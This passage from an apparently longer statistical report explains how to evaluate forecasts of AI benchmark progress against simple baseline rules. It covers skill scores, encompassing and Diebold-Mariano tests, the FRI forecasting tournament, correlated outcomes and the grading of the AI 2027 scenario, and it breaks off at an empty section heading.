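They also showed that a predictor with a small R-squared can be valuable to investors. One had a monthly out-of-sample R-squared of only 0.43%, but they calculated that an investor could have used it to raise average monthly returns by about a third, partly by taking more risk. An R-squared that low would be little help to someone reading a single forecast of next year's FrontierMath score.

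The later evidence mostly supports Welch and Goyal. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov examined the original 17 variables and 29 newer ones, with data up to 2020, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*. The data no longer supported most of the variables as predictors, though a handful still performed reasonably well.

The forecast regression for AI benchmarks gives an in-sample R-squared, because the evaluator fits the line after seeing the outcomes. There is an exact link between the two measures when the rule is the average outcome. Dividing the three parts of the mean squared error by the variance of the outcomes gives

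skill = R² − (1 − b)² × var(f) / var(y) − bias² / var(y).

For the four survey benchmarks, the skill of the forecasts as published is 0.65 − 0.04 − 0.15 = 0.46. An ideal correction could have raised it to 0.65, the R-squared. Even 0.46 isn't a true out-of-sample figure, because nobody knew the average outcome in advance.

### Whether a forecast adds anything to a rule

A forecaster can be less accurate than a simple rule and still know something useful. In this invented example, the trend rule is more accurate than the forecaster.

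| | Outcome | Trend rule | Forecaster | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 32 | 40 | 25 | 33.4 |
| Benchmark B | 50 | 50 | 45 | 47.8 |
| Benchmark C | 62 | 60 | 65 | 62.2 |
| Benchmark D | 76 | 70 | 85 | 76.6 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 104 | 164 | 7 |

The forecaster's skill is 1 − 164/104 = −0.58. Yet the forecaster correctly expected A to fall short of its trend and C and D to exceed theirs, but overestimated the differences. Moving the trend rule's predictions 44% of the way toward the forecaster's removes nearly all the error.

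The encompassing regression finds this information. If r is the rule's forecast, the evaluator fits

y = a + b₁ × f + b₂ × r + e.

If b₁ is 0, the forecast adds nothing once the rule is known. If b₂ is 0, the rule adds nothing to the forecast, and economists say that the forecast "encompasses" the rule. With few targets, it is better to estimate only one number, the weight w in

y − r = w × (f − r) + e.

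The left side is the rule's error, and f − r is how far the forecaster departed from the rule. A weight of 0 means ignoring the forecaster, 1 means ignoring the rule, and values in between mean combining them. Least squares gives

w = Σ(y − r)(f − r) / Σ(f − r)²,

which in the table is 220 / 500 = 0.44. The statistic that Welch and Goyal use to test for encompassing has the same sum of products at its core.

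In the 2025 survey, comparing the median forecasts with no change gives a weight of 1.17, so the forecast gains should have been 17% larger. Comparing them with equal gains gives a weight of −0.42, which would mean adjusting slightly in the opposite direction from the distinctions respondents made between benchmarks. But the 95% confidence interval for this weight runs from about −5.3 to 4.5, so four benchmarks are too few to tell whether those distinctions were informative. The three-coefficient version would not give useful estimates here, because it leaves only one degree of freedom and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.98 with the starting scores.

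To show that the combination would have worked, an evaluator has to estimate w from one forecasting round and apply it to the next, as with recalibration.

### Testing the difference in errors

A skill score above 0 may be luck. The usual check is a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. For each target, the evaluator subtracts the forecast's squared error from the rule's squared error, which gives a difference d. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error. With n independent targets,

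DM = average of d / (standard deviation of d / √n).

Comparing the median forecasts with the no-change rule gives differences of 620, 1,809, 2,155 and 1,497. They average 1,520 with a standard error of 329, so the statistic is 4.6 and the p-value is about 0.02. For the equal-gains rule, the statistic is −0.5 and the p-value is about 0.65. If the four outcomes count as independent, the survey's median forecasts were convincingly better than the no-change rule. They were not clearly worse than the equal-gains rule.

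Pairing forecasts by target matters because some targets are hard for everyone. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 world records for finishing video games quickly. They compared a model that predicted how much each new record would improve on the last with a rule that always predicted no improvement. On their measure based on squared errors, the rule missed by 3.33% and the model by 3.20%. The difference is small because a few huge improvements that nobody could predict dominate both figures, but it was statistically significant (p = 0.00001) because the model did better on almost every record.

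This was a lenient test because it included only cases in which somebody broke the record, so the rule was bound to be wrong. Erdil and Sevilla also forecast what the record would be after eight weeks, whether or not anyone had broken it. The errors were 3.17% for the model and 3.99% for the rule. They then applied a similar model to improvements in the best scores on 435 AI benchmarks, and it again beat the no-improvement rule.

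The test needs adjusting in two situations. The first is when someone makes year-ahead forecasts every month. Successive forecasts then cover mostly the same events, so their errors are correlated and the simple standard error is too small. The second is when a fitted model contains the rule as a special case, as in the stock market studies. If nothing is predictable, the model tends to do worse than the rule because it has an extra coefficient to estimate. Campbell and Thompson note that an out-of-sample R-squared of 0 can therefore be weak evidence of predictability. Welch and Goyal allowed for this by simulating 10,000 histories in which returns were unpredictable and comparing the real result with those.

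### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison between forecasts about AI and simple rules comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

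Individual forecasters did not beat the no-change rule or the trend rule. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile in a normal distribution. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

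FRI reports differences between people in standard deviations and gives the details of the standardisation in its full report, not its summary. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and wasn't statistically significant. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which FRI equates to the 3rd percentile. Participants clearly knew more than the public, but they did no better than two formulas.

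Similar accuracy overall concealed a difference on AI. Four of the outcomes were scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025. FRI gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
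|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

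In all these cases the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. The two groups' nearly equal overall performance therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a tournament with more AI benchmarks would probably have favoured the experts. The success of the simple rules also depends on the mix. A no-change rule would have done badly on MATH and MMLU, so the pooled result is no reason to expect AI benchmark scores to stay flat. Participants did worse than the trend rule, but their forecasts may still contain information that the rule lacks, which the encompassing regression can test.

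FRI had hoped to learn whose views about the long-term future deserve more trust. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to 0, and none was statistically significant. This may be partly because the two camps made similar short-run forecasts and so got similar scores. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of ability, and noise pulls correlations towards 0. So the result gives no grounds for trusting either camp more, but it doesn't show that short-run accuracy is irrelevant to long-run judgement.

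### Comparing people who answered the same questions

People could skip questions in the AI Digest survey, so comparing their average errors could favor those who answered easier questions. Subtracting each question's average error from each person's error corrects for this. Suppose Ana answers only an easy question and misses by 6 points, while Ben answers only a hard one and misses by 15. If the average miss was 5 points on the easy question and 20 on the hard one, Ana did 1 point worse than average and Ben did 5 points better. The averages should come from people with the same information, so answers from before and after the o3 announcement need separate averages.

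The correction assumes that similar groups of people answered each question. If only the best forecasters attempt a hard question, beating their average is harder than beating everyone's. To compare two people, an evaluator can use only the questions both answered, take the difference between their errors on each, and apply the Diebold-Mariano test to those differences. The evaluator first needs to put errors from different questions on a common scale.

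Groups of forecasters can be compared in the same way. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the survey's benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. Their medians were +0.023 and +0.088. The difference in averages wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39) and was tiny compared with the leaderboard's range of about −6 to 2. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.24 for the second group's advantage in average score.

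That interval is narrow because several hundred people took part, but they all forecast the same five benchmarks, so it describes how the groups compared in 2025 and not how they would compare in another year. Epoch AI found that people with short timelines tended to make higher benchmark forecasts. Higher forecasts were generally better on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median forecast was too low, and worse on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. If progress had been faster on all five benchmarks, people with short timelines could have been clearly more accurate than the others without having believed anything different.

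Epoch AI also points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, if they think the scores are weak evidence of progress towards machines that can do every job. That person could agree with someone who has short timelines on every question in the survey, yet expect AGI decades later.

### Luck at the top, and whether it lasts

If 421 equally good forecasters took part in a survey and their scores differed only by luck, the winner would still score about 3 standard deviations above the average, assuming a normal distribution. If one of them were better than all the others by one standard deviation, that person would come first only about 3% of the time. This is 13 times an ordinary respondent's chance, but a reader who assumed that the winner was the best forecaster would nearly always be wrong.

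A forecaster can rank high even if many of her answers were inaccurate. Cotra placed third in the AI Digest survey, but by her own account she was too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and "completely bombed" the revenue question. She ranked high because most other respondents made similar or worse mistakes.

Luck also matters when many entrants compete against one rule. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of a forecasting competition that includes AI systems, ran 527 tests of whether entrants had beaten a simple baseline, and none passed after correction for the number of tests. Without correction, about 26 would be expected to pass at the 5% level even if no entrant was better than the baseline.

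A second forecasting round is the best way to separate ability from luck. If a score is the sum of lasting ability and fresh luck, the expected correlation between people's scores in two rounds is

var(ability) / [var(ability) + var(luck)].

If the correlation between forecasters' scores in two rounds is 0.2, someone who scored 3 standard deviations above average in the first round should expect to score only 0.6 above average in the second. The 2026 AI Digest survey makes it possible to measure this correlation among people who answered both years. If 50 people did, the correlation would need to be about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

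Forecasting ability persists in some fields. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2011–2015 tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which tracking people's accuracy identified forecasters who substantially outperformed baselines. But FRI's results suggest that success in general forecasting tournaments doesn't carry over fully to forecasting AI progress.

Jacob Steinhardt organised a series of AI benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023, with similar results. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on benchmarks such as MATH fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

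Together with FRI's tournament, this is fairly consistent evidence that superforecasters expect too little progress on AI benchmarks. The evidence is less independent than it looks, however, since both projects covered MATH in overlapping years. Forecasters may also rank consistently because they always lean the same way. Someone who always forecasts fast progress will score well in two fast years in a row, and only a slow year can show whether they would have predicted slower progress.

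### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is better suited to measuring persistence because it questions its members repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel began in the summer of 2025 and had completed eight waves of questions by June 2026.

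Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, on the fourth wave, concludes that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts also underestimated progress in the 2022 tournament. However, the new finding is a judgement about where benchmarks are heading, and many of the forecasts it concerns haven't reached their resolution dates.

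Judging forecasts early makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. The best score on a benchmark can pass a forecast months before the deadline, which shows that the forecast was too low, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. Suppose a panel forecasts the year-end scores on ten benchmarks, and five will finish above the forecast and five below it, as expected if the forecasts are good medians. By September, perhaps three scores have already passed their forecasts. An evaluator who counts only the settled cases finds three underestimates and no overestimates. To avoid this, the evaluator can wait for the deadline, or ask panellists for forecasts for intermediate dates and score all of those.

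It can also be unclear whether events have overtaken a forecast. The panel's fifth wave, published in February 2026, included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. In July, FRI reported that AI models had matched them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, the company that works with superforecasters, had already disputed FRI's summary of the fifth wave. *The Copier Line* recounts that Good Judgment also objected to the July claim, because the human scores all came from a single round in July 2024 while the AI systems had kept improving. Anyone scoring the panel on this question first has to decide whether two-year-old human forecasts are a fair standard.

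## Counting how many independent outcomes there are

If all 421 respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey had answered its five benchmark questions, they would have made 2,105 forecasts. But each benchmark has only one best score at the end of the year, so those forecasts could be compared with only five outcomes. The five scores also rose for many of the same reasons, so they count as fewer than five independent outcomes.

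### More forecasters don't add outcomes

A person's error on a benchmark has two parts. One is the surprise in the outcome, u, which is the same for everybody who forecast that benchmark. The other is the person's own error, e. If all of these are independent, then with N people and n benchmarks the variance of the average error is

var(u) / n + var(e) / (N × n).

Adding people shrinks only the second part, the contribution of personal errors. Suppose surprises have a standard deviation of 10 points and personal errors have a standard deviation of 20. With 421 people and five benchmarks, the standard error of the average is 4.49 points, and with infinitely many people it would still be 4.47. An evaluator who treated all 2,105 errors as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.49 points, and could easily mistake an ordinary surprise for strong evidence that forecasters are biased.

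### Why benchmark scores rise together

The formula above assumes that a surprise on one benchmark is unrelated to surprises on the others, which is unlikely for AI. OpenAI's o3, for example, raised the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath at the same time. A training method that helps models reason through long problems can improve their mathematics, programming and hacking, and other companies soon copy it. A shortage of chips could hold back all the scores.

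The best statistical evidence for a common factor comes from the capability scale described earlier. Ho and colleagues gave each AI system a single capability number and checked how well it explained the system's scores on different benchmarks. The average R-squared was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Some exceptions suggest that companies specialise somewhat. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The pattern was reversed on SWE-bench Verified.

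These figures show that systems that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at others, but they don't show how strongly *surprises* are correlated. The sample runs from weak systems to strong ones, and across that range scores on almost any two benchmarks will be correlated, much as height and vocabulary are among children of different ages. To measure the correlation between surprises, an evaluator needs forecast errors from many rounds. The AI Digest survey has completed only one, so for now the evaluator has to assume a value and show how much the results depend on it.

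### The effective number of outcomes

If n errors have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation r, the variance of their average is

(variance of one error / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

For independent errors, the part in square brackets is 1. The effective number of outcomes is the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

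| Correlation between errors | 5 targets | 10 targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the average correlation between targets is r, the effective number of independent targets can't exceed 1/r, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred benchmarks count as no more than two independent ones.

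When a common cause raises all the outcomes in a single round, the errors move together, so the spread between them understates the true uncertainty. On the four percentage benchmarks in the 2025 survey, the median forecasts were 6.55 points too low on average. If the four errors are independent, the standard error of that average is 6.0 points. If their correlation is 0.5, the spread between them reflects only half the variance of each error, and the correct standard error is 13.5 points. The survey therefore gives almost no evidence on whether these forecasters will guess too low next time.

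### How a common shock changes the intercept and the slope

The effective number above applies to an average, such as the bias. The slope of a forecast regression depends instead on differences between targets, which don't change when a shock raises every target equally.

In this invented example, a forecaster predicts how many points scores will rise on each of four benchmarks. In an ordinary year, the forecasts are right apart from some noise. The other three columns show the ordinary year's outcomes after a shock. The first shock adds 10 points to every benchmark, the second adds half of each benchmark's forecast gain, and the third subtracts half of it.

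| | Forecast gain | Ordinary year | Equal boost | Proportional boost | Proportional slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 10 | 14 | 24 | 19 | 9 |
| Benchmark B | 20 | 16 | 26 | 26 | 6 |
| Benchmark C | 30 | 26 | 36 | 41 | 11 |
| Benchmark D | 40 | 44 | 54 | 64 | 24 |
| Bias | | 0 | −10 | −12.5 | 12.5 |
| Intercept | | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| R-squared | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

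The equal boost changes only the intercept. An evaluator who saw only that year couldn't distinguish a forecaster who is always 10 points too low from a good forecaster in a lucky year for AI. The slope and R-squared are the same as in the ordinary year, so they still show that the forecaster knew which benchmarks would gain most.

The proportional shocks change the slope. The same forecaster looks too cautious in the fast year and too bold in the slow one. In general, if a shock of size c affects each target with its own strength g, it changes the slope by

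c × cov(f, g) / var(f).

This is 0 when the shock's strength is unrelated to the forecasts, in which case the shock only adds noise. For example, a new method that helps with images but not with programming would then make the slope less precise without systematically pushing it up or down.

Proportional shocks are probably common in AI. A forecaster who knows that one benchmark is more sensitive to general progress than another will forecast a larger gain for it. If progress is then faster than expected, that benchmark should also exceed its forecast by more. A slope of 1.5 in one round is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is too cautious. A better test is to fit each round separately and see whether the slope stays above 1 in slow years too. An evaluator who pools the rounds should at least give each round its own intercept, so that a good year for AI doesn't look like a difference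 between benchmarks.

### Skill and the number of bets

Investors have a similar problem, because shares also rise and fall together. In *The Fundamental Law of Active Management* (1989), the investment researcher Richard Grinold related a manager's performance to skill and to the number of independent bets:

information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets per year).

The information ratio is the average return above a market index, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. Skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If each bet has a standard deviation of 1 and an expected profit equal to the skill, then n independent bets have a total expected profit of n × skill. The standard deviation of the total is only √n, because gains and losses partly cancel. Dividing the expected profit by this standard deviation gives an information ratio of skill × √n, which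 is the fundamental law of active management.

A manager with a skill of only 0.05 who makes 400 independent bets has an information ratio of 0.05 × √400 = 1. Someone who makes four bets needs a skill of 0.5 to match that. This is why investors can use correlations that would look negligible in a test on a few AI benchmarks.

The law also shows that an evaluator gains little from adding similar benchmarks. Suppose a forecaster with a skill of 0.5 bets on whether five benchmarks will beat expectations. If the five are independent, the ratio is 0.5 × √5 = 1.12. If their surprises have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.67 and the ratio falls to 0.65. Adding five more benchmarks of the same kind would raise it only to 0.67, while adding one unrelated target instead would raise it to 0.82. A survey organiser with room for one more question should therefore ask about something like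 public opinion rather than add another coding test.

Bets on differences are less exposed to this. A manager who buys one car maker's shares and sells another's doesn't need to know how the car industry will do. Similarly, a forecaster can predict that scores will rise more on Cybench than on OSWorld without knowing how fast AI will progress, as long as general progress affects both equally.

### How many targets a test needs

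The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a relationship that really exists. An evaluator who wants 80% power with the usual 5% significance level needs about

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

independent targets. Here r is the true correlation between forecasts and outcomes, not the correlation between errors. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. For a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives about 10 targets. It gives 29 for 0.5 and 85 for 0.3. The seven PhD students who predicted benchmark scores in an earlier section managed a correlation of 0.40, which would take about 47.

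With four independent targets and a true correlation of 0.5, a standard test gives a significant result only about 9% of the time. An evaluator should therefore expect not to find one in the 2025 survey, even if the respondents had considerable skill.

Annual surveys take years to produce this many independent targets. Five benchmarks a year give 30 targets after six years, but removing each year's common shock means subtracting that year's averages, which uses up one comparison a year. Matching 29 independent targets would then take seven years. It would take longer if the shocks were proportional, because each year's shock would affect the slope for all five benchmarks.

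### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is a good test of these ideas because it made many numerical predictions about the same industry over the same period. In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded 15 of them with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For a quantity that rises steadily, the multiplier is the actual change divided by the change in the scenario over the same time. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. The actual rise was 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a multiplier of about 0.19 if measured in points.

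Other quantities were much closer to the forecasts. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, while the scenario had a company reaching that level in June. For METR's time horizon at 80% success, the multiplier is 1.04 against a central path from the authors' model, but 0.66 against the path on the graph they had shared, which contained an error.

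Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, was behind the pace predicted in AI 2027. The scenario came out before a METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. AI 2027's authors then lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their old one for the beginning. The uplift multiplier is therefore low mainly because the starting value was wrong. AI Futures Project says this arguably makes the grading too harsh.

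The authors judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, although they call some of them easy. They had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate the lead at 0 to 2 months.

### Why the weights matter

The overall multiplier depends on how the evaluator combines the 15 predictions. Their mean is 75% and their median is 84%. Summarising each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combining the categories gives between 58% and 66%, depending on whether each step uses means or medians. The AI Futures Project's headline figure was roughly 65%.

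The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, where growth was mostly on pace. Suppose all seven had a multiplier of 1 (100%). For all 15 to average 75%, the other eight would have to average 53%. If there were five categories, and the other four each averaged 53%, giving each category equal weight would reduce compute's share from 47% to 20% and make the overall average (100 + 4 × 53) / 5, or about 62%.

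AI Futures Project prefers weighting by category because it doesn't see compute as central to tracking AI progress. It is more uncertain about what AI companies can achieve with a given amount of compute, and capabilities can be measured directly. These reasons concern relevance, but dependence between the predictions also supports weighting by category. A delay in building data centres, for example, could affect several compute predictions at once. If the correlation between the errors in the seven compute predictions is 0.8, they are worth 1.2 independent outcomes, so treating them as one category is about right. If it is 0.2, they are worth 3.2, and one category gives them too little weight. Weighting by category also gives the lower figure, so AI Futures Project didn't choose it to make its scenario look more accurate.

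All 15 predictions also depend on the general speed of AI progress. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 15 would count as 1.9 independent outcomes. The multiplier is the ratio of actual to forecast change, so a fast or slow year affects it directly, like the proportional shocks in the invented example. The 65% may describe 2025 well, but it is weak evidence that the authors will keep overestimating progress.

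An earlier check shows how much judgement the grading involves. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that, at the end of September 2025, progress was about one month behind the scenario. Counting from the start of April, that is about five months of scenario progress in six months, or a multiplier of roughly 0.83.

### The regrading of August 2026

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which metrics were used and how they were combined.

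The August figure isn't directly comparable with the February one. AI Futures Project removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the very low result on SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI, and left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's compute because it had too little data. Removing a low multiplier raises the average even if nothing has changed, although removing compute predictions that were on pace would lower it. To measure how much progress sped up, an evaluator would have to grade the same predictions on both dates.

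The largest miss in August was a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, which hadn't risen. The authors wonder whether they should have chosen another measure, since AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year ago. They also found that the scenario's "China Wakes Up" section, in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, mostly hadn't come true.

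### From a pace to a date

AI Futures Project also uses the multiplier to predict when later events in the scenario will happen. The calculation stretches the time between the scenario's start and the event:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / multiplier.

The August update applies this to the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a start of 2025.25 (the beginning of April 2025), a scenario date of 2027 and a multiplier of 0.75, the result is

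2025.25 + 1.75 / 0.75 = 2027.58,

or mid-2027. A multiplier of 0.6 gives early 2028. Even with the same predictions and outcomes, the weights matter here. The lowest category figure from February, 58%, gives April 2028, and the median prediction, 84%, gives about the start of May 2027.

This projection assumes that progress continues at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace. In February the authors expected growth in training compute and the number of researchers to slow. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After adjusting for those slowdowns, the authors moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

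It also assumes that one multiplier applies to everything, including events that haven't happened yet. If revenue is on pace and uplift is far behind, the average of the two doesn't show when AI will be able to replace programmers. The scenario also has to be right that progress on these measures leads to the Automated Coder at all. A scenario can correctly predict revenue and benchmark scores for 2026 and still be wrong about what they make possible in 2027.

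Agreement with other methods adds less support than it seems to. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that projections from time horizons, uplift, revenue and the AI 2027 grading all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. But the first three methods use the same underlying model, with parameters chosen by the same people, and the grading also uses time horizons, uplift and revenue. Four methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent methods.

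In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if this is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of AI 2027. Uplift had been further behind schedule than every category except public attention, but this new estimate for one company put a closely related quantity ahead of schedule.

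That estimate is very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own work to reach a very different conclusion. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 predicts. The two results concern different companies and different quantities, so both could be right.

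Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the change is in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. Because these forecasters were responding to the same report, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

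## Testing with few and related outcomes

Ordinary significance tests assume that outcomes are independent, and the approximations they usually use also assume that there are many outcomes. Economists and statisticians have developed methods for related outcomes, but most of these need several forecasting rounds, and the AI Digest survey has completed only one.

### Shuffling the outcomes of one round

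The permutation test needs the least data. R. A. Fisher proposed it in the 1930s for small experiments in which nobody knows how the errors are distributed. The evaluator chooses a measure of agreement between forecasts and outcomes, such as the rank correlation, and calculates it for the real data. The evaluator then pairs the outcomes with the forecasts in every other possible way and recalculates the measure each time. The p-value is the share of all pairings, including the real one, that agree at least as well as the real one.

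Forecasts for four targets can be paired with the outcomes in only 24 ways, so even ranking all four correctly gives a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, in a one-sided test for positive agreement. A two-sided test also counts the exact reverse order, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.083, which is above the 5% level. Five targets have 120 pairings, and the smallest p-values are 0.008 for a one-sided test and 0.017 for a two-sided test.

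On the four percentage benchmarks in the 2025 survey, the rank correlation between the median forecasts and the outcomes is 0.8. Of the 24 ways to pair the forecasts with the outcomes, four give a rank correlation at least that high, so p = 0.17. The ordinary correlation is 0.81, and three of the 24 pairings give one at least that high, so p = 0.125.

These p-values assume that the targets are exchangeable, meaning every pairing would be equally likely if the forecasts contained no information. Raw benchmark scores aren't exchangeable. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was already 55%, so it could not have finished at FrontierMath's 40.7%, but six of the 24 pairings give it that outcome. Leaving those six out raises the p-value for the rank correlation to 4/18, or 0.22.

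A better test keeps each starting score with its benchmark and shuffles only the gains that respondents forecast (27, 33, 35.5 and 38 points). The 24 possible assignments of gains to benchmarks produce forecasts whose correlation with the outcomes ranges from 0.78 to 0.96. The respondents' own forecasts have a correlation of 0.81. Twenty of the 24 assignments, including theirs, reach at least that, so the p-value is 0.83. Their correlation is therefore no evidence that they knew which benchmarks would gain most.

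Related outcomes are a problem for this test when some targets are more closely related than others. If a good year for AI raises every target by the same amount, the targets remain exchangeable. But suppose a forecaster predicts gains of 20 points on four coding benchmarks and 10 points on four mathematics benchmarks, and all four coding benchmarks do gain more than the mathematics ones. Free shuffling gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight gain most. If coding scores always move together, and so do mathematics scores, only two results were possible and the forecaster had an even chance of being right.

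The evaluator can shuffle only among benchmarks on the same subject, which tests whether the forecaster could order them within that subject. The same restriction works for forecasting rounds. With two rounds of four targets each, shuffling within rounds gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairings, and a forecaster who ordered both rounds perfectly would get a p-value of 1/576, or about 0.002.

### One slope per round

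Shares tend to rise and fall together, so the returns of 2,000 shares in one month provide far fewer than 2,000 independent observations. Fama and MacBeth (1973), in *Risk, Return, and Equilibrium*, had to deal with this when they tested the capital asset pricing model. In this model, a share's expected return above the safe interest rate is proportional to its beta, which measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Ødegaard (2022), in *Fama Macbeth type of analysis*, attributes much of the 1973 paper's importance to its method.

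Fama and MacBeth fitted a separate regression across shares for each month and kept the slopes. They then tested the average slope with an ordinary t-test, as if each month had produced a single observation. An evaluator of AI forecasts can do the same with one forecast regression per round. If R rounds give slopes with a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval for the average slope is

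average slope ± t × s / √R,

where t comes from the t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose three rounds have slopes of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the standard error is 0.36 / √3 = 0.21. With three rounds, t is 4.30, and the interval runs from −0.10 to 1.70. It contains both 0 and 1, so we can't rule out either useless or ideal forecasts, even though the three slopes are fairly similar. A fourth round with a slope of 0.8 would leave the average unchanged but narrow the interval to between 0.33 and 1.27, mainly because t falls to 3.18 and there is one more slope to average.

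The method works well with the common shocks described in the previous section. Equal shocks change only the intercepts, which the evaluator ignores. Proportional shocks increase the spread between slopes, which correctly widens the interval. A standard error from a single round can't include this uncertainty, however many benchmarks the round has.

The slopes have to be independent of one another. A burst of rapid progress that lasts two years can raise the slope in both years, and the two slopes will then agree more closely than independent ones would.

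The AI Digest survey will soon have two rounds, the minimum for this method. In raw scores, the slope for 2025 was 0.80. With two slopes, the critical value of t is 12.7, so the average slope would differ significantly from 0 only if the 2026 slope fell between about 0.68 and 0.93. A 2026 slope of 1.5 would raise the average, but the average would not be significant because the two slopes would be too far apart.

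### Groups of unequal precision

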